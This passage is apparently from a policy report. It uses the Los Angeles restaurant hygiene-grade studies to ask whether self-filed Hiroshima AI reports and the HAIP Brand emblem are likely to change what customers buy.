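The best-known evidence that disclosure can change what customers buy comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County inspectors had long scored restaurants on hygiene, but diners rarely saw the results. In January 1998 the county introduced window cards showing a restaurant's grade of A, B or C, or its numerical score if that was below 70. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let owners choose.

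*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after the cards appeared. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores also improved, including where display was voluntary, which fits the unravelling argument.

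Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, but this result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. These findings challenge the health benefits, but diners may still have responded to the cards, and customers may reward a good grade without becoming any safer.

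The cards had several features that Hiroshima reports lack:

| | Los Angeles restaurants | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer sees | One letter | Long answers and dozens of tick-boxes |
| Who judges quality | A county inspector | Nobody, since the company describes itself |
| Where the customer sees it | In the window, before ordering | On the OECD's website |
| Who is covered | Every restaurant the county inspects | Companies that choose to file |
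| How easily the customer can switch | By walking to another restaurant | Often only after months of work |

Diners also had reason to care because they themselves could fall ill. If an AI model mainly endangers people other than its customers, even a clear grade might not affect sales much.

Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grade hardly helped diners choose between them. The HAIP Brand has a similar weakness because every filer can qualify for the same emblem.
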